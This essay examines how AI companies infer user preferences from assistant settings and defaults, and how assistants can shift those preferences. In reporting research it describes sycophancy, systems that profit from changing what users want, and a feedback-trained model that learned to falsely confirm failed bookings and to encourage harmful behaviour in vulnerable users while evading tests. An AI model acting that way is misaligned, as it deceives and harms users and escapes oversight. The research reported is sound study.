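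The company has a commercial reason to follow that data. OpenAI says reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 in November, possibly in response to that goal, to users' requests for warmth, or to both.

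### A model of the loop

A simple model can show when a company that follows its users' settings ends up giving them what they originally wanted. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 100, the default *d* is 50, and everyone's underlying preference *v* is 40. In each round, 70% of users stay on the default and 30% set warmth to *v*. The company then makes the average setting, 0.7*d* + 0.3*v*, its new default.

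If users' preference *v* never changes, the gap between it and the default *d* shrinks by 30% each round, and *d* eventually reaches 40. But if using the assistant also moves *v* a tenth of the way towards *d* each round, the two meet at 42.5.

| Round | Default if *v* stays at 40 | Default if *v* moves | *v* if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
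| 2 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| 10 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

To see why, let *a* be the share of the gap that the company closes in each round (0.3 here), *b* the share that users close (0.1), and *g* the gap at the start. In the first round the default falls by *ag* and the preference rises by *bg*, which leaves a gap of (1 − *a* − *b*)*g*. The same thing happens to the new gap in the next round, so the total rise in the preference is

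*bg*[1 + (1 − *a* − *b*) + (1 − *a* − *b*)² + …] = *g* × *b*/(*a* + *b*),

provided that *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2. With these numbers, *b*/(*a* + *b*) is 1/4, so a quarter of the original 10-point gap becomes permanent.

The result depends on how fast users adapt compared with how fast the company does. If only 10% of users changed the setting, *a* would be 0.1, half the gap would become permanent, and the default would settle at 45. So when people leave settings alone, they slow the company's learning and give its original choice more time to influence them.

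The company could not tell from the final settings whether it had found users' original preference or changed it, because in both cases the default ends up matching what people want and nobody has a reason to adjust it. It could find out by giving two random groups of users different starting defaults, such as 30 and 50, and revising each default using only that group's settings. If preferences are fixed, both groups will end at 40. If they move as in the example, the groups will end at 37.5 and 42.5.

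The most important assumption is that preferences don't tend to return to where they started. If *v* also moved 2% of the way back to 40 in each round, both numbers would eventually return to 40, though the remaining distance would take about 46 rounds to halve. New users with a preference of 40 would have a similar effect on the average. In those cases the original default's influence would fade slowly.

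The model also assumes that people come to want more of what they get. The experiments on using an AI give some support for this, but they also showed that people's enjoyment of a very friendly AI can fade. If users moved a tenth of the gap away from the default each round, both numbers would settle at 35, below the original preference. Timing matters less, since 27% of the gap would become permanent instead of 25% if users adapted before the company took its average. Nobody has measured *b* for a real setting, so the model can't be used to predict how far ChatGPT's defaults have changed what users want.

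*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which the company retrains the model itself. Users pick their favorites from the model's outputs, the company trains the next model on those picks, and users' preferences drift towards what the new model produces. Wei and colleagues prove that, without other training data, an output with a large enough head start eventually replaces all the others. With enough outside data that stays the same from round to round, the system reaches the same mixture wherever it starts.

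Researchers tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data came from a balanced set of real pictures, both versions stayed close to an even mix.

Changing preferences contributed little to the takeover, because the simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Most of the takeover came from repeatedly training on favorites, which has a stronger effect than copying an average setting. With the experiment's settings, the proof guarantees a single outcome only if users' picks make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data, but 10% caused no trouble in the experiment.

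For an AI assistant, the outside data could be judgments from people who have not been using it. OpenAI's filtering of creature words is a narrower remedy because it removes only habits that someone has already noticed.

### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

In the warmth example, the company only copies its users' settings. A system trained to maximize users' approval may also gain by changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, before the sycophantic update. In the usual mathematical model, such a system receives rewards for its actions according to a fixed rule that represents what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change over time, partly in response to the system's actions.

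In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate his first exposure to them at −100. But that exposure would make him a believer, and he would rate each later exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, its best strategy over three or more steps is to convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, unless he was already a believer when the company measured them. In that case, the system would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues note that measuring his preferences again might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. Users whose preference for warmth has moved to 42.5 would likewise say that the new default suits them.

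Their analysis also complicates OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer view can reveal that clickbait attracts attention at first but loses trust later. It also gives a system more time to benefit from changing what a user wants.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, such as the initial, current or final ones. Each could encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. For example, one rule allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In one case, Bob could be a skeptic or a believer in conspiracy theories, and these two versions of him disagree, so the system can't act. These examples show what a perfect optimizer would do, but an assistant may learn something different in training.

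Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to tell the user falsely that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of users. It still gave the others appropriate advice. A company that looked at average ratings or typical conversations could easily miss this, and the manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy.

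Other language models played the users, and the text given to the model hinted at which ones were gullible or dependent. Real users like these may be harder to identify. But an assistant with memory could have similar clues, possibly including the user's choice of preset.

Some later work tries to limit a system's influence without deciding which preferences are right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes caps on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline system. In the warmth example, preferences move by 1 point in the first round and 2.5 points in total, so a cap of 2 points on the total shift would rule out the company's way of updating its default.

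To apply such a cap, the company would have to estimate what users would have wanted otherwise. Their original preference is an unreliable guide, because wants also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will gradually become outdated. If fashions changed and everyone came to want warmer conversation, a company that held users to 40 would be preventing a change it had not caused.

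## Working out preferences from settings

A company that finds a user's warmth set to Default may conclude that she likes it that way. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from a choice on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. How much the company can infer depends on the user's choice set, which is the options she knew about and could have chosen. If she has never opened the menu, her choice set contained only Default.

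### A model of choice

In the standard model, the probability that a person picks option *c* from choice set *C* is

*P*(*c*) = exp(β*u*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*c*′)).

Here *u*(*c*) is how much she values the option, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The sum covers every option *c*′ in the choice set, including *c*. β measures how reliably she picks what she values most. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks her favorite.

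*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) traces models of this kind to research on how people distinguish sensations and travel around cities. Developers now use this model to train language models on people's choices between replies.

Take two users of ChatGPT's Warmth menu, both with β = 1. One wants neutral replies and the other wants warmer ones.

| | Less | Default | More |
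|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the user who wants neutral replies | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability that she picks it | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Value to the user who wants warmer replies | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that she picks it | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

An observer who thinks a user is equally likely to be either kind, and then sees her choose Default, should raise the probability that she wants neutral replies to 0.576/(0.576 + 0.245), or 70%. If her choices are treated as independent, each further choice of Default multiplies the odds by about 2.35. After three choices, the odds are about 13 to 1, or 93%.

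If the user never opened the menu, the right answer is still 50%, no matter how many times we check her setting. Her choice set has only one option, so the top and bottom of the formula are equal and both kinds of user keep Default with probability 1.

Usually the company doesn't know whether a user has seen the menu. Suppose 30% of each kind open it and the rest never do. The neutral user is then on Default with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.576 = 0.873, and the other user with probability 0.773, so seeing Default raises the estimate only to 53%. If the company checks the setting three times and finds Default each time, the estimate falls slightly, to 52%, even if those who open the menu choose afresh each time. It falls because finding Default repeatedly makes it more likely that the user never opened the menu.

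The answer also depends on β. With β = 3, one deliberate choice of Default would raise the estimate from 50% to 95%, because careful users rarely pick the option they like less. A company that overestimates how carefully people choose will therefore infer too much from their settings.

The formula also assumes that the user knows how much she values each option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to choose well. If an observer knows only that someone's choices approach the best ones in the long run, it can work out her favorite in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. The standard model recovers more about her preferences because it assumes that people make small mistakes more often than large ones. A new user trying out presets may not follow that pattern.

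### When people see different menus

In the standard model, adding an option never changes the relative chances of choosing two others. The neutral user is 2.7 times as likely to pick Default as More, whether or not the menu includes Less. The compromise effect breaks this rule, since adding a third camera made the middle one more popular relative to the cheapest. A company that relies on the model will mistake some menu effects for differences in taste.

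Inferring preferences from settings can also make a menu seem to change what people want when it doesn't. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. Most cat people see a menu with only a cat and a dog, while most dog people see one that also includes a fish. Dogs get 50% of the choices on the first menu and 70% on the second because a larger share of the people who see the second are dog people. Nobody picks the fish or changes their mind because of it, but comparing the two menus makes it look as though the fish made dogs more appealing. If everyone saw the same menu, dogs would get 62.5% of the choices with or without the fish.

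In two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel, Tomlinson and colleagues found signs that the other options available affected people's choices, but the model that included those effects fitted no better once the researchers accounted for differences between travelers. A related problem appeared in hotel bookings. A search site tends to show people hotels that already suit them, so they often pick the cheapest, and a simple analysis exaggerates how much they care about price.

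AI companies also give different people different menus. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers have had more control over reasoning than free users, and people who pay probably have harder questions. If subscribers choose long reasoning more often, the extra levels on their menu may not be the main reason. One remedy is to weight each choice by 1 divided by the probability that a person like that would see that menu, so unusual pairings count for more. This works only if the company has recorded whatever determined who saw which menu.

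### Assuming the wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot learns from a person's choices but is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes she considered both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

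The researchers tested such errors in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava, with a goal in one corner. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set. The robot saw this route and used the standard model to infer how much the person minded lava and long journeys, then planned its own route. The researchers classified the errors by whether the robot left out real options, added false ones or did both, and by whether the best route across both sets was really available to the person. They ran 24 tests of each class.

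| Class | Error in the robot's assumed choice set | Could the person have chosen the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds false options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds false options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

Regret is how much worse the robot's route was than the one it would have planned with the right choice set, so negative regret means the error helped. Median regret was zero in every class, because the robot often planned an equally good route anyway. A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain symmetrical conditions such errors cancel out on average.

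The B3 average is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one B3 example, the person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model of her options left out the other route but included several shorter ones with less lava, so it inferred that she liked lava and long journeys, when she actually disliked both.

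The same thing could happen with a warmth setting. Suppose a user wants cool replies but has an old version of the app that offers only More and Much more. She picks More, and the company assumes she chose from the current menu of Less, Default and More.

Suppose she values Less at 2, Default at 1, More at 0 and Much more at −1, while a user who wants warmth values them at 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the company's estimate of the chance that she wants cool replies falls from 50% to 12%. If the company had used her real menu, the estimate would have risen to 73%.

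The grid experiments differ greatly from real people using real menus. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew the choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a fifth grid, they gave the simulated person a plausible bias of considering only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but didn't reach the goal, and its regret was 0.666.

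Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes B3 errors less likely. This is poor advice for interpreting a default setting. In the grids, adding false options tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been. But a user who never opened the menu had only one option, so keeping the default supports no conclusion about what they want, and assuming they had more options can only make the company too confident.

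The researchers hoped that robots would eventually detect such errors and check with the person. Some are easy to spot because the person does something the robot had treated as impossible. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes checking by working out which features a person's demonstrations left unclear and then asking her to compare options. An assistant could do the same by showing a warmer and a cooler reply to someone who has never used the Warmth menu.

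*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by Milli and Dragan, who found that a system does worse when it treats ordinary feedback as deliberate teaching than when it makes the reverse mistake. For example, a user who turns off emoji may just dislike emoji, and an assistant that assumes she is teaching it to be formal could become stiffer than she wants.

### Varying the default

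A company that gives different users different defaults can learn about their preferences without knowing β or who opened the menu. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows what such an experiment can reveal.

Suppose an assistant has two styles, warm and brisk, and the company preselects each for a random half of new users. When warm is the default, 80% end up on it, compared with 45% when brisk is the default. The 45% who switch to warm would presumably also have kept it as the default, and the 20% who switch to brisk would presumably have kept brisk. These two groups are consistent choosers, who end up with the same style whatever the default. The remaining 35% are default followers.

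Consistent choosers make up 65% of users, and 69% of them (45/65) prefer warm. Nobody can tell from one setting whether a user who kept the default is a follower. But when warm is the default, 56% of the users on it (45/80) would have chosen it anyway.

The share of all users who prefer warm could be from 45% to 80%. The lower figure counts only those who always choose warm, and the higher one adds all the followers, who make up 35% of users. The 69% figure applies to everyone only if followers have the same tastes as consistent choosers, and they may not. For example, people who dislike gushing replies might feel strongly enough to change the setting, while people who mildly like warmth leave it alone. In that case, more than 69% of followers would prefer warm.

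The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The company assigns the defaults at random, or in some other way unrelated to users' tastes.
- The default doesn't change which style a person prefers.
- Nobody goes against the default for its own sake, choosing warm only when brisk is preselected and brisk only when warm is.
- People who would choose the same style under either default really do prefer it.

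Some people distrust defaults, like the skeptical shoppers who turned away from a computer's preselected options. If 5% of users always reject the default, they look like consistent choosers in the experiment. The real consistent choosers are then the 40% of users who want warm and the 15% who want brisk, so 73%, not 69%, of them prefer warm. If the company can't put an upper bound on the share of users who always reject the default, it can conclude only that at least 25% of users prefer warm.

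The last assumption fails if something misleads people whichever style they start on. Many users might pick "warm" because they think it means more helpful, and they would be counted as preferring warmth. And if a default makes people sincerely prefer whatever they start with, as seemed to happen with the light bulbs, they have no single preference to recover.

### Narrowing the range

In a 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck applied this method to the retirement plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. The joining rate was 49.1% without automatic enrollment and 85.9% with it. From these rates, they calculated that 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and that 77.7% of those preferred to join. Goldin and Reck doubt that employees took the default as advice, because those who were not automatically enrolled did not shift their savings towards the default rate.

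To narrow the range for all employees, the researchers looked at how preferences varied with consistency. Groups with more consistent choosers also had a larger share who wanted to join. If this means that followers are less keen to join than consistent choosers, the upper limit for all employees falls from 85.9% to 77.7%.

They also made two single estimates. If followers want the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, 75% of all employees prefer to join. If instead, among similar employees, people follow the default when they have little to gain from switching, the share is 69%. Both estimates suggest that most employees wanted to join, but which one is better depends on why people followed the default.

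Another approach is to make people less sensitive to the default without changing what they want. In the warm and brisk experiment, the company could give half of each group a one-tap button for changing the style. Suppose 75% of users with the button end up on warm when it is the default and 55% when it isn't. Only 20% now follow the default, and the possible share of all users who prefer warm narrows to between 55% and 75%. The company also learns what the 15% who stopped following the default prefer. Two thirds of them, or ten of the 15 points, prefer warm. This would fail if the button made one style look better, for example by showing a smiling face.

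### Comparing replies without labels

Asking users to pick between two replies with the menu hidden avoids the influence of the default, the labels and the slider's range. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better through choices than through written instructions. Many did not realize this and left decisions to the AI that was less accurate for them.

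Blind comparisons can show whether people like what a setting does. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When it was told to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers picked questions where memories made a large difference to the answer, so the results don't measure how often memory helps in everyday use.

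The results also depended on the model. With the ordinary instruction, people preferred the answer without memories 59.5% of the time when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both answers, but 36.5% of the time when Claude Opus 5 did. So a user who turns memory off may be rejecting how one model uses it, and might leave it on in another assistant.

Even when labels are hidden, people react to the whole reply, not just the feature that a setting controls. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four unlabelled models. One model's prompt described the participant, giving basic facts such as age and job and, in some cases, a summary of the preferences they had expressed two years earlier. People chose this model's first reply in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without the description. Their preferences had hardly changed over the two years, as 92%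 still agreed with what they had written.

Length was a large part of the reason people were less likely to choose the personalized model's replies first. The personalized prompt produced the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the ordinary model. With each extra 100 characters, the odds that people would choose a reply rose 57%. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalized model was no longer clearly less likely to be people's first choice. A comparison of warm and cool replies should therefore match them on length as well as advice.

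In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated AI replies. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never asked about it. People who said a quality mattered to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it. But their stated priorities did not reliably predict how much weight they gave to the text features the researchers used to represent those qualities, such as cautious phrases for safety.

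Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A setting called "Shorter replies" may therefore reveal more than one called "Efficient". But even ratings are a slow way to learn about one person. When people had a median of six conversations each, adding personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

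Usage data can't easily replace asking people what they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, the model people talked to first, or wrote most to, was their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four models.

### Asking again and trying for longer

People don't always make the same choice twice. In the memory experiment, ten participants rejudged 75 pairs of answers three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

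Researchers can use these repeats to estimate how reliable one choice is. If each person has a fixed favorite and picks it with probability *p* each time, the two choices match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. In the standard model, a *p* of 0.8 means that β times the difference in value between the two answers is ln 4, or about 1.4. Two matching choices would then identify the favorite with a probability of 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Finding a saved setting unchanged on two days doesn't raise the probability in this way, because the user chose it only once.

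The calculation treats every change of answer as noise, but some may be changes of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when they found the case difficult. Some people seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without a clear pattern.

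Keswani and colleagues also repeated each of the six cases within a session, which suggests a way to separate noise from real changes in preference. The changes are probably noise if people contradict themselves as often within an hour as across two weeks, but their preferences may have changed if they contradict themselves mainly between sessions. A company could repeat a comparison of warm and cool replies on the same schedule.

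A trial period gives users time to tire of a style, but it has to end by asking them whether they want to keep it. Allcott and colleagues found that among Google users who accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two days, Bing's share of searches was 66% after a week and 46% after two months. A company that checked the setting after a week would have mistaken many people who later switched back for contented users. Even after two months, the setting was an imperfect guide to what users preferred, since Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive.

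Payments can show how much people care, which a free setting can't. In another group, offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, but offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Many users barely cared which search engine they had, while others cared a good deal. But using a style for weeks in a trial can change what people want.

Blind comparisons could help estimate what users who follow the default prefer, which the experiment with warm and brisk defaults left unknown. Suppose that 57% of a random sample of users pick the warm reply, and that repeated comparisons show that each choice matches the user's preference 80% of the time. Errors pull the observed share towards one half, so the true share who prefer warm is (0.57 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 62%. Since 45% of users always choose the warm setting, the other 17 points must come from the 35% who follow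 the default, so about half of that group prefer warm.

That subtraction assumes that people who choose the warm setting also prefer warm replies. The company can test this by showing unlabeled warm and brisk replies to users who switched to warm when brisk was the default. If many of them pick the brisk reply, they may have liked the idea of a warm assistant more than its replies.

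## Whether chosen settings show what people value

A company could use blind comparisons and randomly assigned defaults to establish that a user prefers warm replies, and still not know what she values. She may think kindness matters in any conversation, or need encouragement to finish a novel, or just be lonely. Values are what a person takes to matter on reflection, so a setting is evidence of them only if several claims hold:

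1. The user chose the setting.
2. People choose what they prefer.
3. What she prefers does not depend on the menu.
4. Her preferences express her values.

If all four are true, a user who sets warmth to More values warmth, or something it helps her achieve. But many people with a default setting never chose it, and even a deliberate choice needs interpretation.

Choices alone can't confirm that people choose what they prefer. In the standard model of choice, the probability that someone picks an option depends on β*u*, her reliability multiplied by the option's value to her. Changing the sign of both leaves the product the same, so someone who likes warmth and usually picks what she likes makes the same choices as someone who hates warmth and usually picks what she hates. The second person is absurd, but her choices don't rule her out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll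 and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that a bias towards simpler explanations doesn't either. To rule her out, an observer has to make assumptions about how people make mistakes.

Preferences and values don't match one to one. Two users who both care about honesty may choose opposite settings for warmth, one because compliments seem false to her and the other because she takes criticism better from a friendly voice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options leaves out why the person ranks them that way. Some values may also have no common measure. A user who cares about both encouragement and frankness may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and choosing more warmth one evening doesn't create such a rate.

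People can also want things they would rather not want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. A user may enjoy praise and choose "More" while wishing she depended on it less. Her setting correctly shows what she prefers but misrepresents her values.

### When a choice should depend on the menu

Most of the menu effects in earlier sections look like mistakes, because an option's position or the presence of a worse option seems irrelevant to how good it is. But some choices reasonably change with the menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who goes without rather than take the last apple in the basket, but who would take one if there were two.

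This breaks a common rule of consistency, that someone who picks an option from a list should still pick it when other options are removed. The guest's choices still make sense, because she likes apples but doesn't want to take the last one. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without also considering something else, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

People can also learn something from a menu. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would rather go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what she thinks of the acquaintance.

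Suppose a warmth menu offers only Less and Default, and a user picks Default because she fears that Less will be rude. The company then adds a level called Harsh, and she switches to Less because she now assumes that Harsh is the rude setting. To the company, this looks just like the compromise effect. But her taste in replies never changed, and she made a sensible inference from the new label.

In a 1997 paper, Sen considers cases in which it matters who chooses. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. A user of an AI assistant might feel the same way about warmth. She enjoys warm replies and keeps the warmth setting at More when the company preselects it, but she never selects More herself because she finds it embarrassing to ask a machine to be nice to her. An experiment that varied the default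 would classify her as a default follower, even though she has a clear and stable preference for warm replies as long as she doesn't have to request them.

One can defend the claim that preferences don't depend on the menu by describing the options in more detail. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, the dinner guest's choices are consistent. But this method can make any set of choices look consistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if the description of each option includes every feature of the situation, each option appears in only one situation, and past choices give no guidance about new ones. Someone has to judge which features matter, and a log of settings doesn't contain that judgment.

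### Do people have a preference before they choose?

Many psychologists think that people often have no preference until somebody asks, so a menu may have no existing preference to hide or distort. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best.

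Much of that evidence concerns preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on how they give their answer. In one study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

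The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding. They listed 13 possible flaws and ran experiments designed to remove them, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have eventually discovered what they preferred, or they may only have learned to give consistent answers.

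Slovic attributes the reversals partly to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so people naming one focus more on the amounts they could win. A slider labeled "warmth" may similarly draw attention to warmth, while someone comparing two whole replies may care more about their length or advice. A user's slider position and her choice of reply could then suggest different preferences without either being the wrong measure.

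Choosing also seems to make people look for reasons. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each was worth to them. Of these people, 41% chose the clean air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had expected this, because clean air is easier to justify choosing. A user might likewise pick Candid over Friendly because it seems more grown-up, then rate friendly replies higher. Her setting would then be better evidence of what she thinks she ought to want than of what she enjoys, and what she thinks she ought to want is arguably closer to a value.

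*The Construction of Preference* (2006), edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, discusses in what sense preferences exist if people rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked.

Itamar Simonson, whose experiments helped establish the compromise effect, argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, he thought this was often because they used methods that made the effects as large as possible. He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that may lie dormant until they experience an option. For example, someone who has never used a blunt assistant may already have a disposition to love one that didn't come from any menu.

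*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that preferences can be both constructed and stable. A user who works out her answer the same way each time will keep reaching the same answer. The paper adds that context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. Letting a user try warm replies therefore doesn't test her disposition alone, because the label "supportive" may change how the replies feel to read.

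A saved setting may outlast the preference that led to it. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision, but that the changes had faded within a week in one case and within 15 minutes in another. Similarly, a user may decide she wants more warmth while looking at the menu, lose that preference by the end of the afternoon, and still have warmth set to More a year later.

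The two sides disagree less about AI settings than they might seem to. When a user picks from an unfamiliar menu, she probably forms much of her preference while choosing, whereas her reaction to a hundred replies probably depends more on lasting dispositions. But reading a hundred replies can also change what she wants, even if she never chose them.

### What would be best for the user?

Suppose a user keeps the preselected setting when it is Default or More, but switches to Default when it is Less. Economists and philosophers disagree about which setting is better for someone like her and how far her choices should decide that.

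The simplest policy is to respect whatever setting a user has. She knows more about her life than the company does, and a company that overrides her "for her own good" may be serving its own interests. Bernheim and Rangel make a more principled argument that choices deserve respect as choices rather than as evidence of a hidden preference. If so, it doesn't matter whether the user had a preference before she saw the menu. The main objection is that her choices conflict, because she keeps More if the company preselected More and Default if it preselected Default. Respecting her setting therefore means endorsing whichever one the company preselected.

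Bernheim and Rangel's own solution is to rely on choices that stay the same however the company presents the options. They describe each choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* covers conditions, such as which option is the default, that may affect the choice but should not count in judging what is good for the person. One option ranks above another if the person never picks the second in any situation where both are available. The user in the example never ends up on Less, so Default and More both rank above it. But when both Default and More are available, she sometimes ends up on one and sometimes on the other, so neither ranks above the other.

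This rule never produces a circular ranking, even when people's choices are circular. Suppose a user who sees two presets at a time picks Candid over Efficient, Efficient over Friendly, and Friendly over Candid, but picks Candid when she sees all three. The rule ranks Candid above Efficient and Efficient above Friendly. It leaves Candid and Friendly unranked relative to each other because she has picked each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any rule that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice.

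The rule doesn't rank the two settings that the user can switch between when the default changes, though this is where a company most needs guidance. Considering more situations can remove rankings but never add them. If the user picked Less even once because of a trick menu, the rule would no longer rank Default and More above Less.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices in which the person misunderstood her options, and using evidence other than the choices themselves to identify these cases. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step in front of traffic because they looked the wrong way, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. A company studying what its users value could similarly leave out the settings of people who never opened the menu, or who thought that "warm" meant "more thorough".

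A user's choices may still conflict even when she understands everything. She might set warmth to More on a miserable evening and to Less the next morning. The company could ask her which choice should count, but her answer would probably depend on her mood at the time. Bernheim and Rangel object that a choice between choices is another choice, so one could keep asking forever which of those should count. Her most frequent choice isn't a safe guide either, because the best choice may be one she made only once, on an afternoon when she compared the replies carefully.

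Their approach also handles Sen's embarrassed user badly. To decide what belongs in *d*, Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone else making the choice for her. If a friend picked the setting, the replies would be just as warm, so their warmth is part of the option. But she would avoid the awkwardness of asking for warmth, so that awkwardness belongs in *d*. Her choices between Default and More then count as conflicting, although she knows exactly what she wants. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions, including some in his work with Rangel.

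### What she would choose without mistakes

A more ambitious answer is to work out what the user would choose if she made no mistakes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized nudges, say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is attractive because the company can correct mistakes while still deferring to the user's own goals. If she chose More because she thought it made answers more accurate, the company should find out what she would choose if she knew it doesn't.

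Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that correcting for people's mistakes may not leave a single answer about what they value. In one of their examples, students who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

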